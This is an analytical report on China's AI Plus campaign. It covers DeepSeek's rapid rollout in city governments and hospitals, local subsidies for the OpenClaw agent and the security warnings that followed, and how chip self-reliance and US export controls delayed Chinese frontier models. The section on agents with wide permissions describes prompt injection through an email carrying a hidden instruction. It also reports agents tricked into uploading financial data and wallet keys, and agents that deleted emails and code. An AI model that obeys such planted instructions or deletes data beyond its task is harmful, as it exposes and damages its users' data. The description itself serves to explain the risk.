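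There is good evidence that AI use in China is large and growing, but little evidence that AI Plus made it grow faster. The figures are too rough to rule out a small effect.

### Is productivity a better test?

In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reads the 70% and 90% goals as signals, much as Sheehan reads AI Plus as a whole. Arcesati would judge the campaign by its economic results and thinks wide adoption matters only if it leads to lasting gains in productivity. Output per worker in each industry would probably be more informative than the number of robots companies have installed.

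Suppose 50 workers make 1,000 pumps a month, or 20 each. The factory installs an AI system, hires five technicians to run it, and now makes 1,100 pumps. The adoption rate rises, but the factory still makes 20 pumps per worker. If it had made 1,100 pumps with the original 50 workers, output per worker would have risen 10%, to 22.

Productivity has weaknesses as a test too. It can rise because a factory bought better machines or closed its worst production line. It can also fall at first, while workers learn a new system. Economic growth could also mislead. Yang expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure, and building a data centre adds to GDP even if few companies use it.

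Individual companies do report gains. A metal company in Qingdao told Xinhua that an AI programming agent had cut development time for new orders by a week and saved more than 3 million yuan a year. A transformer maker in Shenyang said an intelligent production system had cut its product development time by 21%. These are the companies' own estimates, and state media have little reason to report cases where AI produced no savings.

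Chinese officials defend wide use as a way to improve the technology itself. At the press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng said China would use practical applications to drive technical innovation, Yicai reported. Miao Yanliang, chief economist at the investment bank CICC, told Xinhua that the faster a technology has to improve, the more a huge user base helps developers perfect their products. By this argument, faster deployment makes AI capabilities improve faster, so adoption could be worthwhile before it shows up in productivity.

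The mechanism is plausible. Chinese makers of chips for self-driving cars, for example, use feedback from real roads to keep improving their systems, according to People's Daily. But An Yun of the Saizhi Industry Research Institute, who supports the approach, told Economic Daily that having many places to use AI does not guarantee better innovation. Developers also need a way to turn users' experience into improvements.

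The quality of adoption therefore matters to the official argument as well as to Arcesati's. Developers cannot learn from an assistant that nobody uses. A factory may use AI every day but keep its production data secret, so the system improves for that factory while doing little to improve the developer's next general model.

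## What happened when DeepSeek and OpenClaw were rolled out at speed?

Officials in Shenzhen's Longgang district installed DeepSeek's R1 model for their staff in early February 2025, within three weeks of its release. In March 2026, they became the first to propose subsidies for OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can download. Both times, other places followed within days, although the central government had published no order to use either product. DeepSeek's model answers questions and drafts text for officials and doctors, while OpenClaw lets a model act on people's files and accounts.

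### DeepSeek in government offices

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it and use it commercially for free. A city could therefore run the model on its own servers without sending residents' data to the company. Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025) reports that Longgang made the model available to more than 20,000 civil servants and added an assistant for local businesses to the messaging app WeChat. On 10 February, Shenzhen's city government finished installing the full version on its government cloud, Shenzhen Government Online reported.

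At least eight cities had announced by 17 February that they were adopting DeepSeek, according to China Daily. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had done so, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. Roughly a fifth of China's 31 provincial-level and about 330 prefecture-level governments therefore had the model within seven weeks of its release, but nobody counted how many officials used it.

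Most of these governments started with public enquiries and paperwork. Guangzhou planned to use DeepSeek to explain policies and handle hotline calls, according to Macao News (2025). On 18 February, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees" for 240 kinds of administrative work, from checking documents to attracting investors. Beijing's city government followed on 4 March with an app that answers companies' questions about registration and forms.

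Mistakes could do far more harm in some of these uses than in others. In Liaoning, staff on the public hotline used to send about 85% of complex complaints to the right department, and the head of its technical team told China Daily (2025) that DeepSeek had raised this to over 95%. If so, misdirected complex complaints fell from about 150 in every 1,000 to fewer than 50, and a clerk can still forward those. Guiyang used DeepSeek in its emergency dispatch system, where it could recommend first aid before help arrived. Bad advice there could kill someone, although a city official said the system could save lives.

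TRT World's *China adopts DeepSeek artificial intelligence in local governments, ports* (2025) described senior officials in several cities telling their staff how to use the chatbot for analysis and decisions. But the article began by reporting that China had asked local officials to use it, and some early headlines likewise implied a national order. When the Jamestown Foundation's article appeared in March, the central government had not announced whether it would use DeepSeek in its own work. The premier's annual work report called for wide use of large models that month, when dozens of cities already had one. The State Council's AI Plus Opinions came five months later, so they cannot have caused the rollout.

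The central government still had some influence. AI Plus was already a slogan, and the Carnegie Endowment analysts note that after R1's release, China's leaders encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster. A mayor could take this as permission, but a clerk had less choice once the mayor handed out instructions on using DeepSeek. The pressure was therefore probably stronger inside each city than between Beijing and the cities.

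Some governments would have installed a large model in 2025 anyway. Before R1 came out, provincial and local governments were already using more than 50 large models from Chinese companies, according to CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*. DeepSeek made such projects cheaper and gave officials a well-known model to announce. It is hard to say how many of the 72 governments adopted their first large model because of DeepSeek.

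Officials gave few details of their checks. Shenzhen's government said it had tested the model rigorously and would keep a professional team on call around the clock. But the city finished installing R1 three weeks after DeepSeek released it, so the tests before installation can't have lasted longer than that. In Futian, Gao Zeng, a deputy head of the data bureau, said AI could not make independent decisions. This leaves a person responsible, but it protects residents only if that person has time to check the AI's work.

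Futian reported that its AI employees had cut document review time by 90% and kept errors below 5%. These are the district's own figures, and they mostly concern formatting and routine processing. By late March 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's article had found no widespread reports of failures in government services. That is mildly reassuring, but some errors may go unreported because residents may not realize that a chatbot gave them wrong advice.

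There is less evidence on state-owned enterprises, because there is no count comparable to Zhiding's. Three weeks after R1's release, the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan reported using DeepSeek to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals at its gates. It was one of three major ports that had adopted DeepSeek or planned to. R1 works only with text, so other software probably did the recognising, and DeepSeek's role may have been smaller than the port implied.

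### DeepSeek in hospitals

Hospitals moved just as quickly, in a field where mistakes are more dangerous. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. A Sun Yat-sen University hospital was the first to announce a DeepSeek installation, on 10 February, and within a month 33 of the 100 had done so. Only 15 more followed in the next three and a half months, bringing the total by late June to 48 hospitals with 58 separate installations.

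Wider counts show the same rush, though they cover different kinds of institution. In *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, Chen and Miao (2025) counted nearly 90 tertiary hospitals, the highest of China's three levels, that had deployed DeepSeek. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reported that at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by early March, and The Wire China put the figure at more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May.

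Of the 58 hospital installations of DeepSeek, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication. Jiang and colleagues had expected that hospitals might use it mainly for simple office tasks. Half of the installations were meant to help write medical records, and nearly half to arrange appointments. At least 37 ran on the hospital's own equipment, which helps keep patients' data private but does not make the answers more accurate.

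Hospitals mentioned a pre-launch assessment for only 21 of the 58 installations. They published results for 13 and identified risks for five. None explained which test cases it used or how it calculated accuracy. Some may have run tests without publishing them, but Jiang and colleagues believe most skipped a thorough assessment, because so little time passed between R1's release and its installation.

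Hospitals also reported higher diagnostic accuracy than researchers found. The hospitals' figures ranged from 90% to 100%, while in the studies Jiang and colleagues reviewed, DeepSeek matched a known correct diagnosis in 62% to 89% of cases. The comparison is rough, because none of the studies tested a hospital's installed system and some of their cases may have been harder.

Most of this research was published after the hospitals' rollouts. The first study came out on 28 February, and only one other appeared before April. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 test cases. A test of that size has about a four-in-five chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 100.

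In April 2025, a team that included Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical school, warned in the American medical journal JAMA that DeepSeek's tendency to produce "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" could lead to "substantial clinical risk", The Star reported. The team also raised privacy concerns. The incorrect outputs are a problem of accuracy more than misalignment, but they fit the first two steps by which haste could cause harm, since hospitals had little time to test and many installed the same model at once.

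Hospitals had reasons to hurry that had little to do with a government target. Jiang and colleagues think praise on social media made hospitals afraid of looking backward. Health technology companies were also racing to add DeepSeek to their products while their share prices rose, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Integration Gives China’s Health Care Stocks Shot In the Arm* (2025). Some doctors liked DeepSeek. A neurologist in Nanjing, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database, said it saved time by turning a few keywords into a medical record, though doctors still had to make the medical decisions.

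The state also encouraged hospitals to use AI. In 2024, before R1 existed, the National Health Commission listed more than 80 uses for AI in healthcare, and Beijing's city government later publicised how prominent hospitals there were using AI models. China's rules on generative AI placed most duties on companies that provide models and few on hospitals that install them. Jiang and colleagues want regulators to make hospitals validate these systems and report the results.

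### Did doctors keep using it?

The best later evidence suggests that many medical staff had access to DeepSeek but did not use it for one of its main purposes. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical staff at 102 institutions across China. About 43% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, and the share was higher in the east than in the centre or west. But 80% of all respondents had never used it to help write clinical records.

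Some of that 80% worked where DeepSeek was not available. About 247 respondents said their institution had it, and 121 had used it for records at some point. Even if all 121 worked at those institutions, they would be only about half of the respondents there. Liu and colleagues recruited through professional networks and online platforms, so their sample may overrepresent enthusiasts. They also asked specifically about records, and a doctor who never uses DeepSeek for them may still ask it about a diagnosis.

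Low use makes the hospital rollout less dangerous and less useful than the number of installations suggests. The survey does not show whether any hospital has switched its system off, because people answered it only once.

At least one early government system survived and grew more powerful. Futian kept developing its AI employees and launched a second version that used OpenClaw over the weekend of 7 and 8 March 2026, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026). The 2025 rollout had given the district a supplier, a set of tasks and staff who were used to working with AI, so adding an agent took less effort than starting from scratch.

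### OpenClaw and the March 2026 subsidies

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. Gordon (2026) explains in the Fortune article *‘Raise a lobster’* that OpenClaw is not itself a model. The user chooses a model, and OpenClaw lets it break a goal into smaller tasks, use other programs and remember what it has done. An OpenClaw agent can check a person's email and answer some of it, or make a booking. Chinese users called running an agent "raising a lobster" because OpenClaw's logo is a red lobster.

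| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Tencent engineers install OpenClaw for free in Shenzhen; nearly 1,000 people queue |
| 7 March | Longgang publishes draft subsidies |
| 7–8 March | Futian launches its OpenClaw-based system for government work |
| 9 March | Wuxi's high-tech zone publishes draft subsidies |
| 10 March | Shenzhen's Longhua district publishes its draft; the national cyber emergency team issues a warning |
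| 11 March | MIIT's vulnerability database publishes safety guidance; news breaks of a warning to government bodies and state-owned enterprises |
| 16 March | Guangdong publishes a three-year plan for one-person companies that use AI agents |

On 1 January, Shenzhen began a two-year plan to attract founders who use AI to run a company alone, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). Longgang district presented its ten draft measures on OpenClaw as a way to carry out that plan and AI Plus. Having these policies already in place helps explain how the district could publish the measures one day after the queue outside Tencent.

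News reports gave different sums for these measures, partly because they mixed subsidies with investments. Gordon described Longgang's offer as grants of up to 10 million yuan. In the Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, the 10 million is equity investment in early-stage projects, so public funds would receive shares in return. The subsidies are smaller. A company could claim up to 40% of the cost of buying or building an OpenClaw system, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year. The district would also pay up to 2 million yuan to people who contribute important code or build certain applications, and 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device that comes with the agent ready to use.

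Hefei's high-tech zone offered vouchers of up to 10 million yuan for computing power, 2 million for using models and 1 million for data, according to China Securities Journal (2026). Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan and emphasized industrial uses. Longhua offered up to 20 million for key agent projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). These figures are all maximums and give little indication of what a typical company would get.

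Six districts in different cities published drafts of nearly identical measures within a week, according to *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng's (2026) analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics. Cheng thinks districts have begun to compete over how many agents run in their area and how much computing power they consume, instead of how many companies they attract. That would reward actual use more than free offices do. But computing power is a poor measure of useful work, since an agent that keeps repeating a failed task can consume more of it than one that finishes quickly.

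Longgang's draft said little about safety. The district promised to remove personal details from the public data it shared, but none of the ten measures required a security test for a subsidy. The draft also included a prize of up to 1 million yuan for exemplary uses of OpenClaw in fields such as government services and healthcare. Wuxi, by contrast, proposed exploring a service centre to help companies comply with AI rules.

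### How much demand came without a subsidy?

Subsidies cannot explain the first wave of OpenClaw use, because the districts had only published draft subsidy plans for comment. People queued at Tencent the day before Longgang's draft came out, and others paid engineers 500 yuan to install the agent at home. At most, the drafts could have encouraged companies that expected money later.

Cloud companies had their own reason to promote OpenClaw. They sell the models and computing power it uses, and an agent sends far more requests to a model than a person typing questions does. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and JD.com all adopted OpenClaw or released something similar within weeks. MiniMax and Moonshot, two developers of leading models, also launched their own versions. *China's OpenClaw craze* (Fang, 2026) reports that OpenClaw had 20 million monthly users by the start of April, though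 that figure does not separate users in China from those elsewhere.

One state-backed offer did reach users immediately. The National Supercomputing Internet Platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens over two weeks, then charged 0.1 yuan per million, according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*. At that later price, the free tokens were worth 1 yuan. The offer may have helped people try the agent without setting up a payment, but it's unlikely that many installed OpenClaw to save that amount.

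DeepSeek had an even larger public following before most public bodies adopted it. Its app had more than 190 million monthly users by March 2025, according to figures from the data company QuestMobile that Wang and Zhou cite, so many staff in the hospitals and city offices installing it already knew it from home. In both cases, the official programmes began after the product had become popular.

### Why an agent with wide permissions is risky

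An agent with access to files and accounts can do more damage than a chatbot, and OpenClaw is most useful to people who give it a lot of access.

Suppose a shop owner lets an agent read and reply to customers' emails. A stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the shop's latest bank statement. The model receives both the owner's request and the stranger's email as text, and it may follow the stranger's instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attack works because the agent can read private files, read text from strangers and send messages. Removing any one of these abilities stops this theft but makes the agent less convenient.

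Gordon reports that attackers have already tricked OpenClaw agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. In other cases, agents have deleted emails and collections of code. Such deletions can happen without an attacker. An agent asked to tidy an inbox may delete a contract because it misunderstood what the person wanted to keep, which is a small example of misalignment.

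When many people depend on the same agent, a single fault can also affect many of them at once. On 24 March 2026, an OpenClaw update disabled many of the plug-ins that connect the agent to other programs, including one for WeChat, according to DoNews' *openclaw*. This was an ordinary software fault, and the developers promised to fix it quickly. But an update that made the agent more likely to delete files would have reached users just as fast.

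### The warnings

Baptista reports in *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* that regulators were already warning about OpenClaw's access to personal data when news of Longgang's draft spread on 9 March. The national cyber emergency team issued its warning the next day. On 11 March, the vulnerability database affiliated with MIIT published guidance on reducing the risks. Cheng notes that the database had flagged serious risks from badly configured installations.

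The limits on office use are less clear. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report from 11 March that government agencies and state-owned enterprises had received warnings against installing OpenClaw on work devices. China Policy also says the warnings were reported, and neither account quotes a public document. An office could have understood the warnings as a ban or as strong advice.

Either way, they conflicted with what some local governments were doing. Futian's system was only days old. It collected and reviewed seven kinds of document for people who wanted to change a health permit, then sent an official an assessment within minutes. This check had previously taken up to a working day. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) praised the system on 13 March, two days after the reported warning. Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist at the company that built it, said it ran inside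 a government network with existing security protections and that departments across the country were asking for similar systems.

Futian's version may well have been safer than a copy of OpenClaw that an official downloaded onto an office laptop. A central supplier can limit what an agent does and keep it away from untrusted websites, and Futian's agent advised officials instead of issuing permits. But Xiao has an interest in selling the product, and China Daily described no independent test.

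Companies still released agents after the warnings, though the warnings may have changed what they sold. By 22 March, the cyber emergency team and other bodies had published a guide to using OpenClaw safely. That day, Baidu launched a version for businesses that runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks for permission before certain operations. Tencent followed on 2 April with a business version that had several layers of security, DoNews reported. Business customers might have demanded these features without an official warning, so the timing is only weak evidence that the warnings caused them.

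### What became of the subsidies

It is unclear whether Longgang ever adopted its draft. The published text would last three years but leaves the start date blank. Support for the same kind of business continued under a broader label. On 16 March, five days after the reported warning on work devices, Guangdong province published a plan that aims for 100 hubs for AI-powered one-person companies and 1,000 leading companies of this type by 2028, according to Macao News' *Guangdong is supporting AI-enabled one-person companies with a new action plan*.

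Later local policies mostly subsidise computing power, models or "agents" in general. Shanghai's Yangpu district began a one-year programme for one-person companies (OPCs) on 13 May as part of the city's AI Plus work, according to the Shanghai government's *Yangpu unveils 1-year support package for OPC startups* (2026). Beijing's Dongcheng district offers OPCs half the cost of computing power or models, up to 1 million yuan, under its *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施*. Beijing's districts had offered nothing specific to OpenClaw in March, so their support came late and did not name OpenClaw.

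The Qianhai Authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*, from another part of Shenzhen, still names OpenClaw. It includes help with installing the agent on a platform that founders can try for free for up to three months. Officials elsewhere may have avoided the name because of the warnings. They may also have wanted a policy that would outlast one product, which is sensible because the popular agents change every few months.

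Local governments were still in a hurry in the summer. Dongcheng gave the public only seven days in July to comment on its draft because businesses wanted the support urgently, according to Beijing News's *北京多区竞发“英雄帖” AI“一人公司”迎来黄金时代* (2026). In August, a district of Wenzhou offered founders vouchers for computing power, models and data, and up to three months in a rent-free flat, according to Xinhua's *护航AI“一人公司” 浙江温州鹿城发布OPC“十条举措”* (2026). But in June, Zhou (2026) had asked in *Keeping heads above the water* whether government policy had inflated a bubble in one-person companies, and reported that industry experts expected many to fail.

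Meanwhile, safety advice about agents had begun to reach developers as well as users. In March, the advice from the emergency team and the vulnerability database was mainly about how to run OpenClaw more safely. The safety requirements in MIIT's September software plan are better suited to faults like OpenClaw's because they apply to the products themselves.

### What differed between the two rollouts

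The DeepSeek and OpenClaw rollouts are two of the most famous in recent Chinese AI, and both began in one of the country's richest technology cities. They can show that fast deployment happens without a central order, but not how often it happens or how quickly the same offices would have moved without encouragement from Beijing.

In both cases, a developer released a free product, the public took it up, and Longgang's officials acted before most others. Local governments used DeepSeek themselves and had it in public services within weeks. With OpenClaw, most of them instead offered to pay other people to use it, and they had probably paid out little money by the time the warnings arrived.

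The warnings came at very different speeds. At least seven weeks passed between DeepSeek's first installation in a leading hospital and the JAMA article, written by researchers who had no power to stop anyone. An official warning about OpenClaw came three days after Longgang's draft, although the agent had been available for about four months. One likely reason for the difference is that China has public bodies whose job is to report software vulnerabilities, which covers problems like leaked passwords but not plausible wrong diagnoses.

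Neither warning visibly reversed local policy. Hospital adoption had slowed before the JAMA article, and health authorities later set a goal of AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030. After the OpenClaw warnings, provinces and districts continued to support AI agents, while central bodies tried to keep OpenClaw off government computers. A local official could follow both policies by subsidising agents for companies and keeping them out of government offices.

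OpenClaw's first users could abandon it more easily than hospitals can abandon DeepSeek. The engineers who charged to install OpenClaw would also remove it for a fee, and people who had it removed mostly went back to doing the same tasks by hand. A hospital that has connected DeepSeek to its records and appointments has to retrain staff and repair those connections if it wants to stop using it. Futian will face a similar problem if its officials come to rely on the agent to check permit documents.

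## Does the drive for self-reliance speed up or slow down frontier models?

Chinese cities installed DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025, but DeepSeek took 15 months to release its next flagship, V4. One reported cause is that officials had urged the company to train on Chinese chips that were not yet good enough. So the drive for self-reliance seems to have slowed at least one frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The same drive has given Chinese chipmakers customers and experience, which could make later models less dependent on US government decisions.

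### Does Beijing want general AI?

A delay of a few months matters more if China's government is racing to build AGI than if it mainly wants cheap, useful models for factories. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that AGI is now an explicit state goal. In 2017, the State Council included models and theory for general AI in its research aims. In 2020, Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. By 2023, the city had promised to explore new paths to AGI, and Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

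Chan (2026) takes the opposite view. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US Congress, the Brookings Institution researcher said that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and are not aiming for AGI. A month earlier, Chan had argued in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies compete mainly to make models efficient, get people to use them and build them into physical products such as robots.

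It is hard to tell from this behaviour what Chinese developers would prefer. A company that is short of chips has to get more out of each one, whatever its final goal. Chan acknowledges that shortages of chips and capital partly explain the behaviour. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. With Microsoft's budget and chips, Alibaba might pursue the same goal as the American companies.

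Developers often talk about AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called it a certainty and described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) that the company had always aimed for AGI. But these are the ambitions of private companies, and one chief executive's speech is too little evidence for Johnson's conclusion, drawn from Wu's remark, that the party-state itself now considers AGI attainable and necessary.

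Some of Johnson's evidence from official documents is also weaker than it looks. In June 2025, MIIT told officials to plan for "general large models" (通用大模型) alongside industry-specific ones, and Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But the Chinese word for "general" here also means "general-purpose", so the phrase covers an ordinary chatbot. Johnson also reads the AI Plus targets for smart devices and agents as a benchmark for "applied AGI", although a new phone with an AI assistant might count towards them.

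The Five-Year Plan doesn't perfectly fit either account. It promises to explore paths to general AI, which is more than Chan's testimony suggests, but reserves "extraordinary measures" for chips and other basic technologies. Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also thinks the government cares far more about hardware than models, and would be very surprised if the government spent the billions needed to support open-source models.

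Most likely, Beijing funds some research on general AI and does not want to be left behind, but its crash programme is for chips.

### Why training needs better chips than everyday use

To train a model, developers run huge amounts of text through it and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, after each step. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results because they all update the same model. If one chip stops or sends its results late, the others wait.

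Running a finished model, called inference, is easier to divide up. Each small group of chips can hold its own copy of the model and answer different people's questions. If one group is slow, only its users wait a little longer.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which fails once in 30,000 hours on average. A chip will then fail about every three hours. If each recovery takes 20 minutes, training takes about a ninth longer than it would without failures. With chips that fail once in 10,000 hours, a chip fails every hour and training takes a third longer. In a data centre used only to answer questions, the same failure would interrupt one small group of chips.

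The numbers are invented, but the weaknesses are real. People in the industry told the Financial Times that Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's in stability, connectivity and software, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. All three matter more in training than in inference. Part of the software problem is that Chinese developers have long written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. To move to Huawei's chips, they have to adapt that code to a different system and find the faults this introduces.

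### What Washington restricts

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023.

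The limits on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to replace the chips. Without the latest lithography machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest circuits in several passes on older machines, which ruins more chips and makes the rest more expensive. Chan considers this the main short-term bottleneck. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that, adjusted for quality, this equals one week of American production.

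Some Chinese developers got round the controls by using smuggled chips or renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Renting was possible because the controls mainly covered shipments of hardware, so a developer in Beijing could train a model on machines in Malaysia without importing them.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China.

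The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, added up across a data centre and any others linked to it. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. That is enough for research and for serving many customers, but far fewer than a leading developer would normally want for training a frontier model.

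Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It is too new to have changed any model's training record, so the only evidence on its effects is what developers expect.

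### How Beijing favours Chinese chips

Beijing has itself discouraged purchases of foreign chips. When Washington let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in 2025, Chinese authorities required a security review of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy Chinese ones in the meantime, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

Reuters reported a stricter measure on 5 November 2025, under which new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Trivium China noted that most data centres take at least some state money, so only a few private projects would be exempt.

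The authorities did not publish this guidance as a regulation, so they can make exceptions. It covers data centres in China, but not the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. A private developer could therefore avoid the purchasing guidance by training overseas, until the American rule made that harder.

Chinese chipmakers have gained from the policy. Cambricon made a profit of 1.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, after losing 533 million a year earlier. Yeo and Li (2025), in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, linked the rise to Beijing's encouragement of Chinese technology. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half of that. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the market.

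US export controls also contributed to this change, since customers who cannot buy the best Nvidia chips will consider Chinese ones more seriously. But Beijing required Chinese chips in the data centres covered by the November 2025 guidance.

### What happened to DeepSeek's next model

After R1 made DeepSeek famous, Chinese regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend processors, the Financial Times reported. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on the Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. According to The Decoder, the problems delayed R2's launch, which had been planned for May 2025, and gave competitors a head start.

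Chinese reporting supports much of this account but adds other causes. Sources told 36Kr, a technology news site quoted by ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting to different chips. They also described disagreements over the direction of training and said V4 was late partly because the company had changed how it made decisions. Shortages of computing power and cash led DeepSeek to put off training a model that also generates images. The company lost researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and others during the same period.

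V4 came out in April 2026, 11 months after the planned date for R2. The attempt to use Huawei's chips probably caused at most 11 months of delay, and likely less, because the other problems also contributed. ChinaTalk estimates that pressure to prove Chinese chips could do the job "probably" led to the failed run and delayed V4 by months.

In ChinaTalk's view, DeepSeek also faced more pressure to use Chinese chips than any other developer, while its rivals relied on smuggled chips and Nvidia machines abroad. If so, becoming an AI champion slowed DeepSeek down, and other Chinese developers may not have lost as much time.

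This kind of delay does not by itself make a model safer. Engineers who spend an extra three months repairing failed training runs are not using that time to check how the finished model behaves.

### Which delays came from Washington and which from Beijing?

Suppose a developer with unlimited access to American chips would finish a model in January. American export controls leave it with fewer chips, so it would finish in April. Chinese officials then persuade it to try Chinese chips first, the attempt fails, and it finishes in August on the American chips it already had. Of the seven-month delay, three months are due to the export controls and four to the officials' advice.

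In real cases, it is harder to separate the effects of Beijing's self-reliance drive from those of US export controls, because Beijing would have less reason to favour Chinese chips if Washington had not restricted American ones. R2 is a clearer case than most, because DeepSeek had Nvidia chips and returned to them after the attempt with Huawei's failed. Export controls alone therefore did not force it to spend that time on Huawei's chips. But even without pressure from Beijing, DeepSeek might have tried them as protection against losing access to Nvidia's.

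| Model | Reported delay | Role of Chinese policy | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Missed a May 2025 launch | Officials encouraged a switch to Huawei chips | Export controls limited the supply of Nvidia chips |
| DeepSeek V4 | Months | Expectation that DeepSeek would use Chinese chips | Shortage of computing power |
| Zhipu GLM-5.5 | Missed November 2026; possibly early 2027 or later | None reported | Companies' barriers to copying; remote-access rule |
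| Moonshot's next major models | Gap between releases could grow from 6 months to 12 or more | None reported | Remote-access rule, if it cuts off overseas computing entirely |

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the two most recent cases. Zhipu (Z.AI) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model underlying GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation, and said the new US rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

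Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, though it may still get some access through licences or smaller data centres. Both accounts come from unnamed people, and a developer that is running late has a reason to blame foreign restrictions. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds that a flagship model at DeepSeek is also stalling.

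Distillation means training one model on answers from a stronger one. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The method saves computing power because a developer can repeatedly use answers that took a lot of computation to produce. When OpenAI or Anthropic blocks the accounts that collect such answers, a Chinese developer has to produce more of its own training material.

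People dispute how much distillation has helped China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, quotes an American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. Chan also thinks there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and points to original Chinese research that American researchers recognise.

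Distillation fits awkwardly with self-reliance because a model can run entirely on Chinese chips and still have gained some of its skills from an American company's model. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they don't tell companies to copy American models. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

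### What the pressure has built

Several Chinese chipmakers had V4 running on the day it was released, according to the market research company TrendForce (2026). Previously, only Nvidia had supported new models on release day, and other companies' chips usually took months longer. A city that wants a new model on Chinese hardware may therefore no longer have to wait.

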